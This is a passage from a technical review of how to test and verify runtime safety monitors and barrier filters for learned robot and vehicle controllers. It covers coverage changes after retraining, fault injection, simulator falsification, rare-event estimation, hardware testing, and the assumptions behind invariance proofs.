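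| Pedestrians / vehicles | Crashes per km without monitor, 2nd → 5th | Coverage, 2nd → 5th | Crashes per km with monitor, 2nd → 5th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 15 | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| 60 / 15 | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| 30 / 30 | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| 60 / 30 | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With 30 pedestrians and 30 vehicles, the fifth controller crashed 26% less often than the second when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did. With the monitor, the fifth controller also did worse than the second in the other three settings, although the 4% rise in default traffic could easily be chance. The monitor still helped every controller, but a larger share of the second controller's mistakes happened to be ones it could correct.

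A developer who had measured coverage with the second controller and assumed it was the same for the fifth would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth, averaged over the four settings. The measured rate was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to reassess the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller. This reassessment removes much of the convenience that leads engineers to use a separate monitor.

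Further training did not always make the monitored car less safe. The car was safer with the fifth controller than with the first in all four settings. The controllers came from a single training run, so the study cannot show how often further training would make the car less safe. Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that this can happen, and say that it may be common or rare in real vehicles. There appears to be no published replication with better-trained controllers or repeated training runs.

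They also ask whether using the monitor's alerts as a training signal would reduce coverage further. This is a more pressing question with distillation, which trains the controller on exactly the situations that the filter handles well. To answer it, researchers would need to measure the monitor's coverage before and after such training.

### Two kinds of hazard

A small example shows how a better controller can lead to more accidents. Suppose a car's monitor faces two kinds of demand. It prevents harm in 95% of the easy ones, such as a vehicle braking directly ahead, and in 40% of the hard ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from the side. Before further training, the car meets 9 easy demands and 1 hard demand per 1,000 km. Training teaches the controller to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, but also to pass parked cars faster.

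| | Easy demands | Hard demands | All demands | Accidents | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.60 = 1.05 | 89.5% |
| After training | 0.9 | 2.1 | 3 | 0.9 × 0.05 + 2.1 × 0.60 ≈ 1.31 | 56.5% |

After training, demands fall by 70%, so the car would be much safer than before if it had no monitor. With the monitor, though, it has about a quarter more accidents than before. The unchanged monitor handles each kind of demand exactly as well as it did, and its overall coverage falls only because the mix of demands has changed.

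Coverage can fall even as the car becomes safer. If hard demands had stayed at 1, overall coverage would still have dropped to about 66%, but accidents would have fallen from 1.05 to about 0.65. Accidents exceed 1.05 only if hard demands rise above 1.675. If the monitor's coverage of each kind of demand stays fixed, accidents can increase only when at least one kind becomes more frequent. The monitored car of Terrosi and colleagues did worse with the fifth controller, so some situations that its monitor handled badly must have become more common or harder to handle.

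Developers can save some testing by measuring coverage separately for each kind of hazard. After an update, they can then use the new mixture of demands to recalculate the accident rate. In the example, this gives the correct rate of 1.31, whereas applying the old overall coverage to 3 demands gives about 0.32. The method fails if the update changes the difficulty of demands within one kind or creates a kind that nobody has listed.

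### Controllers that fail in different ways

Switching to a different controller design can change the failures more than further training would. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) compared three designs in simulation using SafeContract, a monitor that checks only motor commands. VQ-BeT selects movements from a learned set of discrete codes. Diffusion Policy starts with random noise and refines it into a smooth movement. ACT, which LabGuard also used, produces a batch of future commands at once. VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy pushed a T-shaped block into place, while ACT controlled two arms, with 14 joints in total, to hand over a cube.

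SafeContract limits each joint's position and speed to ranges calculated from demonstrations. It recorded 772 speed violations with Diffusion Policy, 1,847 with VQ-BeT and 4,758 with ACT, and reduced the command each time. Success rates changed little, from 58% to 57% for Diffusion Policy, 56.5% to 54.5% for VQ-BeT and 62% to 56% for ACT. The limits may have lowered ACT's success rate, but with only 50 episodes per condition, its 6-point drop has a margin of error of about 19 points.

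Gupta then tested which signals distinguished failed episodes from successful ones. Each score below is the probability that a failed episode has a higher value of the signal than a successful one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. *Jerk* measures how abruptly the acceleration changes, and the *reversal rate* is how often a joint's command changes sign.

| Signal | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
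|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Speed violations | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

VQ-BeT tended to fail with jerky, oscillating movements, which measuring jerk reveals. Diffusion Policy moved smoothly even when it failed, and often stalled. ACT mostly failed by making plausible movements that did not accomplish the task. Counting speed violations was no better than guessing for Diffusion Policy and ACT, but it scored 0.69 for VQ-BeT, the same as jerk scored for ACT. Gupta's description of speed violations as uninformative for all three designs is therefore too strong.

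These scores concern task failure, not harm, and a speed limit can prevent injuries even if it does not predict whether a robot will finish its task. Gupta calculated the signals over whole episodes, so the scores do not show whether a warning would come early enough to act on. ACT performed a different task from the other two, so it is hard to separate the effects of its design and its task.

The comparison between VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy is cleaner because they shared a task, starting seeds and limits. If a team replaced VQ-BeT with Diffusion Policy and kept the same jerk alarm, the alarm's score would fall from 0.88 to 0.41. The reversal rate would be a better choice for both, but it would also miss some failures. As Gupta notes, a robot can move perfectly well towards the wrong object, and no monitor that receives only motor commands can detect that.

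## Tests that create the hazard on purpose

Engineers often create demands on the monitor because waiting for them to occur is slow. The staged scenarios for LabGuard did this with a script instead of a controller. Other tests make something go wrong while the robot is moving and the monitor is running.

### Putting a bad controller in charge

Engineers can replace the good controller with one that makes many mistakes. Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025), in *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, tested a filter that keeps a vehicle on the road this way. They undertrained a reinforcement-learning policy so that it could not reliably avoid the road's edges, then let it drive a simulated vehicle 16 cm long through four road layouts. After each collision, the vehicle restarted at a random position. Over five 30-second runs per layout, the policy averaged 28.6,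 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions per run without the filter and none with it.

The unfiltered runs contained 364 collisions in ten minutes of simulated driving. The filtered vehicle followed different paths, and nobody counted how often it needed the filter to intervene, so these collisions can't be treated as 364 independent tests that the filter passed. It is more cautious to treat each run as one trial. None of the 20 filtered runs contained a collision, which implies with 95% confidence that fewer than about 14% of such runs would.

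The simulated vehicle could also brake at up to 40 m/s², about four times gravitational acceleration. Xu and colleagues warn that the filter may have no permitted action when the lane narrows abruptly, especially if the limits on acceleration and steering are tight. The result may therefore not hold for a vehicle with weaker brakes.

Testers can also replace the learned controller with one that fails in a way they choose. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, simulated an F-16 whose automation adds corrections to the pilot's commands. The automation was not learned, but the same method applies to learned controllers. Their filter limits the corrections so that the pilot's workload and the aircraft's motion stay close to what a model predicts for the pilot flying alone. They tested the filter with working automation and with four bad versions.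 The table gives the tracking error relative to the pilot alone, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Automation | Error without filter | Error with filter | Time filter was active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | −30.2% | −12.9% | 57.7% |
| Drifting further and further off | +13.8% | +0.9% | 100% |
| Frozen at one command | +7.5% | −0.5% | 100% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% | 67.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% | 97.2% |

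The filter prevented most of the damage from each fault. In the run with working automation, however, it also eliminated more than half of the improvement that the automation would have brought.

The drifting fault also exposed a weakness in an earlier filter, which calculated its limits from the aircraft's actual motion. As the fault slowly pushed the aircraft off course, the limits moved with it. A test with only sudden faults might not have revealed this weakness.

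### Injecting faults into commands, sensors and timing

In *fault injection*, engineers leave the controller unchanged and corrupt something around it. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor for a robot arm controlled by the vision-language-action policy π0.5. The monitor uses a learned measure of danger that should not rise on average while the robot behaves as it did in training. It keeps a running score that increases when the measure rises and decreases when it falls. When the score reaches a threshold, the monitor stops the arm and locks its joints.

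The researchers injected six faults. Three rotated the arm's horizontal commands by 90, 137 or 180 degrees, and a fourth combined the 90-degree rotation with a dead zone in which small commands had no effect. The other two pushed the hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. They tested each fault on three tasks, with ten starting states per task, for a total of 180 runs. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 runs without the monitor and in 19 with it, a coverage of 77%. The monitor raised no alarms in fault-free runs. In most of the misses, the fault drove the arm out within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor's score could reach the threshold.

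The result depended heavily on that threshold. Cao, Wu and colleagues chose one that starts low, which raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% of episodes. Coverage with this threshold was 77%. For the same faults, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs with a constant threshold and in 65 with one that starts high, so coverage fell to 52% and 22% respectively.

A sensor fault alone may not create a demand on the monitor. Suppose the wall robot's controller and monitor share a distance sensor that reads 0.2 m too high. The controller turns back at a reading of 0.8 m, which is now a true distance of 0.6 m, so the robot stays safe. But the monitor would not brake until the true distance fell below 0.15 m, which is too late because the robot needs 0.25 m to stop. Engineers who inject only the sensor fault will see an uneventful run. To discover that the monitor no longer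 protects the robot, they have to make the controller fail as well.

Timing faults can be as dangerous as wrong commands. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) injected eight kinds of fault into simulated two-armed robots that had learned controllers but no monitor. One fault made an arm release an object before the other arm was ready, which led to a safety violation in all 200 runs. Another held back one arm's commands for four controller calls, and 68 of 200 runs contained a violation.

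### Starting close to the limit

Engineers can also start the robot where the monitor should soon have to act. Suppose they start the wall robot at full speed from ten distances between 0.36 m and 0.45 m, 1 cm apart, with a controller that never turns back. The correct monitor stops the robot in time in all ten runs, while the monitor with the wrong braking figure always brakes too late. These ten short runs reveal a fault that thousands of ordinary episodes would not.

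The starting states have to be fair. At 0.20 m and full speed, no monitor could stop the robot in time, so a collision from there does not count as a monitor failure. A robot that starts from rest at 0.40 m may never reach full speed, which makes the test too easy. If the monitor uses past readings, the test also has to supply the readings it would have collected on a real approach.

Jäger and colleagues applied a similar idea to a simulated robot on a winding path. They injected faults at the outermost parts of the bends, as a worst case. The robot had to stay within 1 m of the path, and over ten runs it strayed by at most 0.894 m.

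### Searching a simulator for failures

All these tests depend on engineers guessing which situations will be difficult. In *falsification*, an optimiser chooses the situations instead. Each simulated run receives a score for how close it came to breaking a safety rule, and the optimiser uses the scores to choose the next situation.

For the wall robot, the score could be the gap that remains when the robot stops. Suppose the controller has failed, and the optimiser can vary the starting position and the strength of the brakes. In the first run, braking begins 0.32 m from the wall and leaves a gap of 7 cm. A different starting position moves the start of braking to 0.27 m and cuts the gap to 2 cm. The optimiser keeps that position and weakens the brakes from 2 to 1.8 m/s². The robot now needs about 0.28 m to stop, so it hits the wall.

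Tian and colleagues mention two automated test generators for physical systems. PSY-TaLiRo generates tests that violate timing rules, and DriveFuzz alters driving scenarios in a simulator until the vehicle behaves dangerously.

*Adaptive stress testing* also accounts for how likely each failure is. It often uses reinforcement learning to choose disturbances step by step, with a higher reward for failures that ordinary conditions could plausibly cause. Aviation researchers introduced the method to look for near mid-air collisions in simulations of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. For the wall robot, brakes at half strength would cause a collision from any starting position, but that fault may be very unlikely. A likelier failure combines a check at almost exactly 0.35 m with brakes only slightly weaker than normal. Engineers would learn from this failure that the monitor's threshold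 leaves no margin for brake wear.

A search favours runs that are likely to fail, so the share that fail does not estimate the monitor's miss rate. Finding no failure is also weak evidence if the search was short or could not vary the right conditions.

The choice of tests matters even without an optimiser. Tian and colleagues compared several methods of choosing tests, running 600 tests with each. Random selection from a list of valid faults revealed 39 distinct patterns of unsafe behaviour, compared with 27 for their own more systematic method and 8 for a fixed rule. But the systematic method covered all 74 combinations of task, controller and fault in every repetition, while random selection covered 59 to 63. The simulator's ordinary random variation of the scene, with no injected fault, produced no recorded violations in 600 runs.

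### Estimating how often rare failures happen

Engineers can also use simulation to estimate how often failures happen when they are too rare to wait for. In *importance sampling*, they make the causes of a failure more common in the simulation, then give each failure less weight in the estimate to compensate.

Suppose the wall robot's controller fails to turn back in one episode in 1,000 and, independently, the floor is wet in one episode in 1,000. On a dry floor, the monitor always stops the robot in time. On a wet floor, the robot needs 0.29 m to stop, but the monitor still assumes 0.25 m. Braking begins somewhere between 0.25 m and 0.35 m, so about 40% of controller failures on a wet floor end in a collision. The collision rate is therefore

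0.001 × 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.4 per million episodes.

An ordinary simulation would need 2.5 million episodes to produce one collision on average. Engineers instead run 1,000 episodes in which the controller fails half the time and the floor is wet half the time. Both happen in about 250 episodes, and about 100 of those end in a collision. Each cause is now 500 times as common as in reality, so each collision has a weight of

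(0.001 / 0.5) × (0.001 / 0.5) = 0.000004.

The estimated rate is 100 × 0.000004 / 1,000, which is again 0.4 per million.

The weights also correct the estimate of the monitor's coverage. The controller failed in about 500 simulated episodes and the monitor missed 100 of these failures, an apparent coverage of 80%. In real operation, the floor is dry in 99.9% of controller failures, so coverage is 99.96%.

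This estimate assumes that the monitor always works on a dry floor. The simulation contains about 250 dry demands, all without a collision, which on its own can't rule out a miss rate of up to 1.2%. A 1.2% miss rate would allow about 12 collisions per million episodes, 30 times the estimate. Making wet floors more common provides a lot of evidence about wet floors but little about other causes of failure.

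*Splitting* saves the simulator's state whenever the robot comes within a set distance of the hazard, then runs many continuations from there. Suppose 1 episode in 100 brings the robot within 0.6 m of the wall, 1 in 100 continuations from there reaches 0.35 m, and 1 in 100 from there ends in a collision. Multiplying the three gives a collision rate of one in a million. With 10,000 runs at each stage, about 100 per stage would reach the next distance or, in the last stage, collide. In 30,000 ordinary episodes, there would probably be no collision. The continuations must include some randomness, or they will all repeat the original run.

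Both methods need realistic probabilities as inputs. If wet floors are ten times as common as the engineers assume, the true collision rate in the first example is ten times their estimate.

### What a good test records

A test report should first show, using a measure independent of the monitor, whether each run placed a demand on the monitor. Tian and colleagues checked 1,600 injected faults and found that all had taken effect, but only 1,230 exposed the controller to the intended hazard and only 699 led to a safety violation. If engineers scored a monitor by the share of those 1,600 runs without a violation, a disconnected monitor would score 56%.

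One way to identify demands is to repeat each run without the monitor, as Terrosi and colleagues did. Tian and colleagues also ran each test with a fault that changed nothing, to check that the test itself did not cause violations. None of these 1,600 control runs contained a violation.

A clumsy controller can make demands on a safety monitor hard to recognise, because it may come close to causing a hazard without completing it. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated robots on instructions such as inserting an object into a power socket, and recorded both completed hazards and the point at which completion was imminent. A policy called NORA completed the socket task in 34% of runs and reached that point in 62%. For another policy, VLA-Adapter, the figures were 36% and 46%. NORA would seem slightly safer if only completions were counted, although it came close to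 completion more often.

The report should also say when the monitor detected the hazard and how much time was left to act. In one run by Cao, Wu and colleagues, the arm left its workspace at step 206 without the monitor. With the monitor, the alarm came at step 154, 52 steps earlier. Without these times, engineers cannot tell whether the monitor missed a demand because it failed to detect the hazard or because it detected it too late.

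Engineers need to record outcomes separately from alarms, because an alarm does not always prevent harm. The monitor raised alarms in 137 of the 180 faulty runs, but without the monitor the arm left the workspace in only 83. At least 54 alarms therefore came in runs where the arm would have stayed inside. Engineers may still want the monitor to stop the arm in those runs, because each contained a real fault.

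Finally, the test needs matched safe cases to measure false interventions. Chen and colleagues paired each unsafe task with safe ones that require similar movements, such as putting a power bank on a tray instead of on a hot stove. They then tested a safety layer in which a vision-language model checks the instruction and the camera image, and holds the robot still if it judges the task unsafe.

| Hazard | Unsafe cases flagged | Safe cases flagged |
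|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Injury to people | 93% | 22% |
| Food contamination | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Damage to or loss of property | 0% | 0% |

The perfect score for fire is less impressive given the false alarms in a third of safe cases. A smaller model that received only the camera image flagged every case, safe or unsafe, so a test without safe cases would have made it look like a perfect detector.

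### Whether provoked hazards resemble real ones

The main objection to all these tests is that the deployed controller may cause different hazards from the ones tested. An undertrained policy hits the road's edge many times a minute, often in situations that a good policy handles easily. A good policy's rare mistakes may happen at higher speed or in unusual places, where the monitor is less effective. In Terrosi and colleagues' car simulation, a team that tested only with an early version of the controller would have overestimated the monitor's coverage of a later one.

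Provoked hazards can also be harder to handle than real ones. The faults that drove the arm out of its workspace within 39 steps may be more abrupt than anything π0.5 would do on its own. When Jäger and colleagues reversed a real robot's turn commands, recovery often took several seconds. With a learned controller and no injected fault, the monitor intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. This suggests the faults were harsher than the learned controller's own mistakes, but three runs are too few to estimate the monitor's coverage of those mistakes.

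One reply is to reweight the results by each hazard type's share of real demands, as in the example of easy and hard demands.

If holding the robot still always prevents the harm, the detection rates in the table equal coverage. Coverage would then be 95% for a kitchen robot whose hazards are 50% fire, 30% electrical and 20% food, and about 30% for a tidying robot whose hazards are 60% property, 20% food and 20% chemical.

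Reweighting assumes that engineers know each hazard type's share of real demands, which is hard to measure when those demands are rare. It also assumes that provoked and real hazards of the same type are equally difficult, and that the list of types is complete. If a tenth of the kitchen robot's demands belong to an unlisted type, its coverage could be from about 86% to 96%.

Another response is to retest the monitor with the current controller after every update. Chen and colleagues found that further training on only safe tasks also made robots better at unsafe ones. An update that looks harmless can therefore give the monitor more unsafe behavior to stop.

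Retesting works only if the updated controller still produces enough demands to measure the monitor's miss rate. In trials on a real arm, Chen and colleagues gave 500 unsafe instructions to π0, an earlier policy than π0.5. It completed 198 when trained only on safe tasks, and 2 when its training also included examples of refusal. At the lower rate, engineers would need about 15,000 trials to collect the 59 demands needed to put a monitor's miss rate below 5%. They would probably have to provoke hazards again, and the same objection would apply.

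As a compromise, engineers can start from a recorded near miss. They rebuild a moment when the deployed robot came unusually close to a hazard in a simulator, and make the controller fail from there. For example, if the wall robot once came within 0.45 m of the wall before turning, the test starts from that state and removes the turn. The deployed controller produced the starting situation, but engineers still invent the failure. The method assumes that accidents begin like near misses, but a controller that completely misreads a scene may cause an accident without a near miss first. The logs must also contain enough detail to rebuild the scene, and simulated people and vehicles must react realistically.

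The objection is weaker for monitors whose decision depends only on the robot's state and the proposed action. The wall monitor responds the same way to an undertrained policy and a well-trained one if both propose the same action in the same state. Engineers can therefore check whether their tests covered the relevant states and actions, whichever controller produced them. This is harder for a monitor that relies on camera images, because nobody can list all the images it might receive.

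### From simulation to hardware

Simulated tests can also give the wrong answer because the simulator is inaccurate. Jäger and colleagues reversed turn commands in three settings: a simulation that used the same equations of motion as the monitor, a simulation in the robot simulator Gazebo that added wheel slip and sensor noise, and the real robot. For each look-ahead time, the table shows the largest deviation from the path, which should have stayed within 1 m.

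| Monitor's look-ahead | Idealised simulation | Gazebo | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | not tested | 0.89 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The shortest look-ahead passed 4,000 idealised runs and then failed badly on the real robot. More idealised runs would not have exposed the problem, because the simulator and the monitor shared the same errors. The problem did appear in Gazebo, but less severely than on the real robot, since a half-second look-ahead passed in Gazebo and failed on hardware.

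Singh and colleagues propose that a claim about deployment should be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on, so a large simulated test suite cannot make up for an unmeasured braking distance. They warn that simulators with idealised grippers and perfectly regular clocks can hide unsafe contact. One intermediate step is a hardware-in-the-loop rig, which connects real equipment to a simulated environment. In their example, a warehouse robot's real gripper handles a contained load inside a guarded cell, and a safety relay trips if the contact force is too high. This setup tests real timing and forces, but not contact with people.

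Tests on a complete robot need harmless substitutes for whatever it might damage. Chen and colleagues used a soft mannequin in place of a baby and replaced other hazards with stand-ins that kept the appearance and wording relevant to the policy. An operator stood by with an emergency stop, and the arm could move only within a set area. However, a mannequin does not reach for a knife or move away, and a detector trained on real people may not recognise it.

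Reducing the robot's speed is another common precaution, but it can hide faults. At 1 m/s, the wall monitor that assumes brakes twice as strong as the real ones always brakes too late. At 0.5 m/s, the robot travels only 0.05 m between checks and needs about 0.06 m to stop, while the monitor starts braking between 0.03 m and 0.08 m from the wall. The robot then stops in time from three in eight starting positions, so a single slow test could easily pass. A full-speed test against a foam wall would reveal the fault on the first run.

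## Proofs that hold for any controller, and what they leave out

When engineers test a monitor by provoking hazards, they test it only in the situations they think to create. A proof can cover every situation that a model of the robot allows, including every action the controller might propose. It can therefore be valid for a monitor that has never intervened, and it remains valid when developers retrain the controller.

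### Why the proof does not depend on the controller

The proof for the wall monitor is short. Suppose the motors limit the robot to 1 m/s and full braking slows it at 2 m/s². At every check until braking begins, the robot is then at least 0.25 m from the wall, which is enough to stop:

1. The first check happens at 0.25 m or more.
2. If a check finds the robot at 0.35 m or more, the monitor passes the controller's action. Whatever that action is, the robot covers at most 0.10 m before the next check, so it will still be at least 0.25 m away.
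3. If a check finds the robot closer than 0.35 m, the monitor brakes. Steps 1 and 2 guarantee that at least 0.25 m remains, so the robot stops in time.

The proof assumes nothing about the controller except that it cannot exceed the motors' top speed. The monitor would therefore keep the robot from the wall just as reliably if the network proposed random actions as if it were well trained. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with penalising dangerous motions during training, which makes them rarer on average but does not rule them out.

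The proof for a barrier filter works differently. Take the filter with α(*h*) = 2*h*, which keeps the rate of change of *h*, plus 2*h*, at zero or above. Multiply *h* by e^(2*t*), where *t* is the time in seconds. The product changes at the rate

e^(2*t*) × (rate of change of *h* + 2*h*),

which is never negative. The product therefore never falls below its starting value, *h*(0), and

*h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0) e^(−2*t*).

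A robot that starts 0.5 m from the wall is at least 0.07 m away after one second and never reaches the wall, whatever commands the controller outputs.

For other choices of α, Autenrieb and colleagues use a theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. At the edge of the set, *h* is zero, so the barrier condition does not allow *h* to decrease. The robot can move only inwards or along the edge, so a trajectory that starts inside the set stays inside. Control engineers call such a set *forward invariant*.

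### What the proof assumes

The argument holds only if the robot starts in a safe state, the model is correct, the monitor knows the robot's true state, and there is always a permitted action and enough time to apply it. Any of these conditions can fail on a real robot, often with no visible effect in normal operation.

A robot with inertia can start clear of the wall but outside the set of states that the proof covers. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) gives the extra conditions for such robots. With a multiplier of 2, the starting speed must be at most twice the distance to the wall. A robot that is 0.3 m away and moving at 1 m/s has broken no limit, but the proof covers only speeds up to 0.6 m/s at that distance. A robot can end up in such a state if someone restarts the monitor while the robot is moving, or if a person steps out from behind a shelf just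 ahead.

The proofs assume a correct model. Yang, Liu and colleagues list changes in friction, payload, contact conditions and wear that can invalidate one. For example, if a load makes the wall robot a quarter heavier and the braking force stays the same, its stopping distance grows from 0.25 m to about 0.31 m. The monitor would then sometimes brake too late, as on the wet floor in the earlier example.

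The model also has to describe people. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) prove that their filter prevents harmful contact between a robot arm and a person. The proof assumes limits on the person's speed and acceleration, the error and delay in the measurements, and how far the arm strays from its commanded path, so it does not cover someone who moves faster than assumed.

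The monitor acts on an estimate of the robot's surroundings, which may differ from their true state. In an example from Yang, Liu and colleagues, an impact shifts a robot's camera mount, so an obstacle seems further from the planned path than it is. The planner chooses a route that passes too close. As the robot turns, the obstacle leaves the camera's view, and the robot keeps using the incorrect estimate. A collision monitor that uses the same estimate may accept the route too. A proximity sensor on a separate mount could reveal the error, but a second sensor helps less if it shares the first one's power supply, clock or calibration.

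Engineers can allow for a known amount of error. If the wall robot's distance sensor is accurate to within 0.05 m, raising the threshold from 0.35 m to 0.40 m makes the proof valid again. The proof then depends on the sensor staying within that tolerance.

The proofs require that some action always satisfies every safety condition, but two conditions can conflict. Suppose the wall robot is 0.2 m from the wall, and a person 0.2 m behind it is walking toward it at 1 m/s. The barrier condition for the wall limits the robot to 0.4 m/s. A matching condition for the person allows the gap behind the robot to shrink at no more than 0.4 m/s, so the robot would have to drive forward at 0.6 m/s or more. No speed satisfies both conditions, so the filter has no safe action to return.

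Autenrieb and colleagues expect the upper and lower limits to conflict rarely in their application, a simulated missile, because the missile usually approaches only one limit at a time. A monitor with a backup action avoids such conflicts as long as its model is right, because it allows a step only if the backup will still work afterwards.

The barrier proof assumes that the filter corrects the action continuously, but a real filter holds each command until its next calculation. At 0.4 m from the wall, the example filter permits a speed of 0.8 m/s. If its computer then stalls for 0.6 s, the robot hits the wall, because at that speed it would cover 0.48 m.

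Even a calculation that finishes on time can use an old observation, like the distance reading that was one step old. Yang, Liu and colleagues therefore measure the age of an estimate from the moment the sensor recorded the data.

Besides checking timing and distance, engineers can measure the robot's deceleration during normal operation, provided it brakes at full strength when it stops at its destination. The proof then uses these measurements to cover emergencies that have not happened, but it still assumes that the motors carry out the monitor's commands.

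### A verified monitor with unverified thresholds

A proof about a monitor's software may cover much less than the robot's motion. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a monitor for robots that work beside people. The monitor is written in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can also check proofs. It reads the distance between robot and person, the robot's speed, the contact force and an emergency signal. It compares the first three with thresholds and rates the risk as safe, warning, danger or emergency. The robot continues if the rating is safe, slows down if it is warning, makes a protective stop if it is danger, and makes an emergency stop if it is emergency.

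Rashid proved three main properties for every possible combination of thresholds and readings:

- The monitor never chooses an action that its policy forbids for the current risk rating.
- It lets the robot continue unrestricted only if it has rated the risk as safe.
- It always chooses the mildest action that the policy permits.

The proofs apply to the code that runs, so there is no separate implementation where a programmer could introduce a mistake. They would rule out a reversed comparison or a forgotten case, even if that case had never come up in operation.

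The theorems hold for every combination of thresholds, including bad ones. If an engineer types 0.05 m instead of the intended 0.50 m for the stop distance, the monitor will not make a protective stop when a person is 0.1 m away, yet all three theorems remain true. In the theorems, "danger" means only that a reading has crossed the number someone entered. Rashid intends the stop distance to be smaller than the warning distance, but the theorems do not require this. He leaves validating the thresholds to whoever installs the monitor.

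The theorems also contain no equation of motion. The monitor evaluates each set of readings separately, so the proof doesn't show that a robot told to stop will do so before it reaches the person. In the wall example, a similar proof would show that the monitor brakes whenever its inequality fails, but not that 0.35 m is enough distance to stop. That proof would also hold for the monitor with the wrong braking figure and the one whose distance reading is a step old.

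Rashid demonstrated the monitor on seven sample states and has not yet connected it to a physical robot or live sensors. The proofs do not cover how the sensor data is collected. An installer would therefore need to add a stopping-distance calculation and evidence about the sensors before the theorems could support a claim about people's safety.

### How an active filter changes the controlled system

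Even a complete invariance proof shows only that the robot will not cross the stated limit. The robot could still behave in other ways its designers did not intend.

Autenrieb and colleagues show this with a small system that has two state variables and one input *u*:

rate of change of *x*₁ = *x*₂

rate of change of *x*₂ = 25*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 20*u*

The system is unstable without control. Engineers describe its behaviour under control by its *poles*, numbers that determine what happens to a small disturbance. The disturbance dies away if every pole has a negative real part, and grows if any pole has a positive one. If a pole is at zero, part of the disturbance persists.

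The controller in the example is not learned. It places the poles at −6 ± 3i, so disturbances die away quickly. Its gain margin is 8.14 decibels, so the feedback strength could be wrong by a factor of about 2.5 before stability was at risk. Its phase margin, which measures tolerance to delay, is 47.2 degrees.

A barrier filter then keeps *x*₂ between −30 and 30:

| Filter | Poles | Gain margin | Phase margin |
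|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 ± 3i | 8.14 dB | 47.2° |
| Inactive | −6 ± 3i | 8.14 dB | 47.2° |
| Active | 0 and −15 | 0 dB | 0° |

The first two rows are identical because an inactive filter passes every action unchanged. Measurements in normal operation would therefore not reveal the result in the third row.

A short calculation explains the new poles. When *x*₂ is close to 30, the filter chooses *u* so that the barrier condition is only just met. The poles correspond to α(*h*) = 15*h*, which gives

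rate of change of *x*₂ = 15(30 − *x*₂).

The variable *x*₁ no longer appears on the right-hand side, because the filter has replaced the controller's feedback. While the filter is active, nothing corrects a disturbance to *x*₁, which is why there is a pole at zero.

Because the margin is lost, a small error in the model can make the system unstable. The filter removes *x*₁ from the equation by cancelling the term 25*x*₁. If the true coefficient is 26, a term *x*₁ is left over and the poles move to about 0.07 and −15.07, so disturbances grow slowly while the filter is active. With the original controller and no filter, the system would stay comfortably stable despite the same error.

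In Autenrieb and colleagues' simulations, however, every filtered trajectory stayed within the limits and still reached its target. The poles describe the system only while the filter is active. Near *x*₂ = 30, *x*₁ rises by almost 30 units per second, so the system soon moves to a region where the controller no longer pushes against the limit. The lost margins would matter more for a robot that stays at a limit for long.

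Autenrieb and colleagues propose that the filter change the controller's target instead of its motor commands. The controller's own feedback then keeps working while the filter is active. The poles can still move, because the corrected target depends on the robot's state and so adds another feedback path. Autenrieb and colleagues prove that the poles stay within a chosen region if the correction does not react too strongly to changes in the state.

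This remedy gives up some of the original proof's independence from the controller, which is what makes that proof attractive. The filter needs a model of the robot and its controller together, and the model has to change whenever the controller does. Such a model is easy to write down for the linear controller that Autenrieb and colleagues use, but it would be very hard to write down for a neural network that acts on camera images.

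### Limits that hold while other quantities grow

A filter can also keep its limit while another part of the system runs out of control. Choi and colleagues construct a case in which the controller alone would have kept everything stable. The system has three variables:

rate of change of *x*₁ = *x*₂

rate of change of *x*₂ = *u*

rate of change of *x*₃ = 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃

The safety limit is *x*₁ ≥ 0. The filter enforces it with the barrier conditions for a system with inertia, which keep both *x*₁ and 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ at zero or above.

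The sum of these two quantities is 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, so it cannot be negative either. The third equation then implies that *x*₃ grows at a rate of at least *x*₃. If *x*₃ starts at 1, it will be at least e⁵, or about 148, after five seconds. The controller could bring *x*₃ down only by making 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ negative for a while, which the filter prevents.

Without the filter, the controller in the simulated run would have reduced *x*₁ faster than the barrier condition allows, but *x*₁ would have stayed within the safety limit, at zero or above. The filter therefore made a false intervention, which turned a stable system into an unstable one. A safety log that recorded only *x*₁ would have shown no problem.

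When Choi and colleagues reversed the sign of the last term, so that *x*₃ tends to shrink on its own, the filtered system stayed bounded and reached its target. Engineers can check the equations for this difference before deployment. Choi and colleagues advise against using the filter if the equations resemble those of the unstable version.

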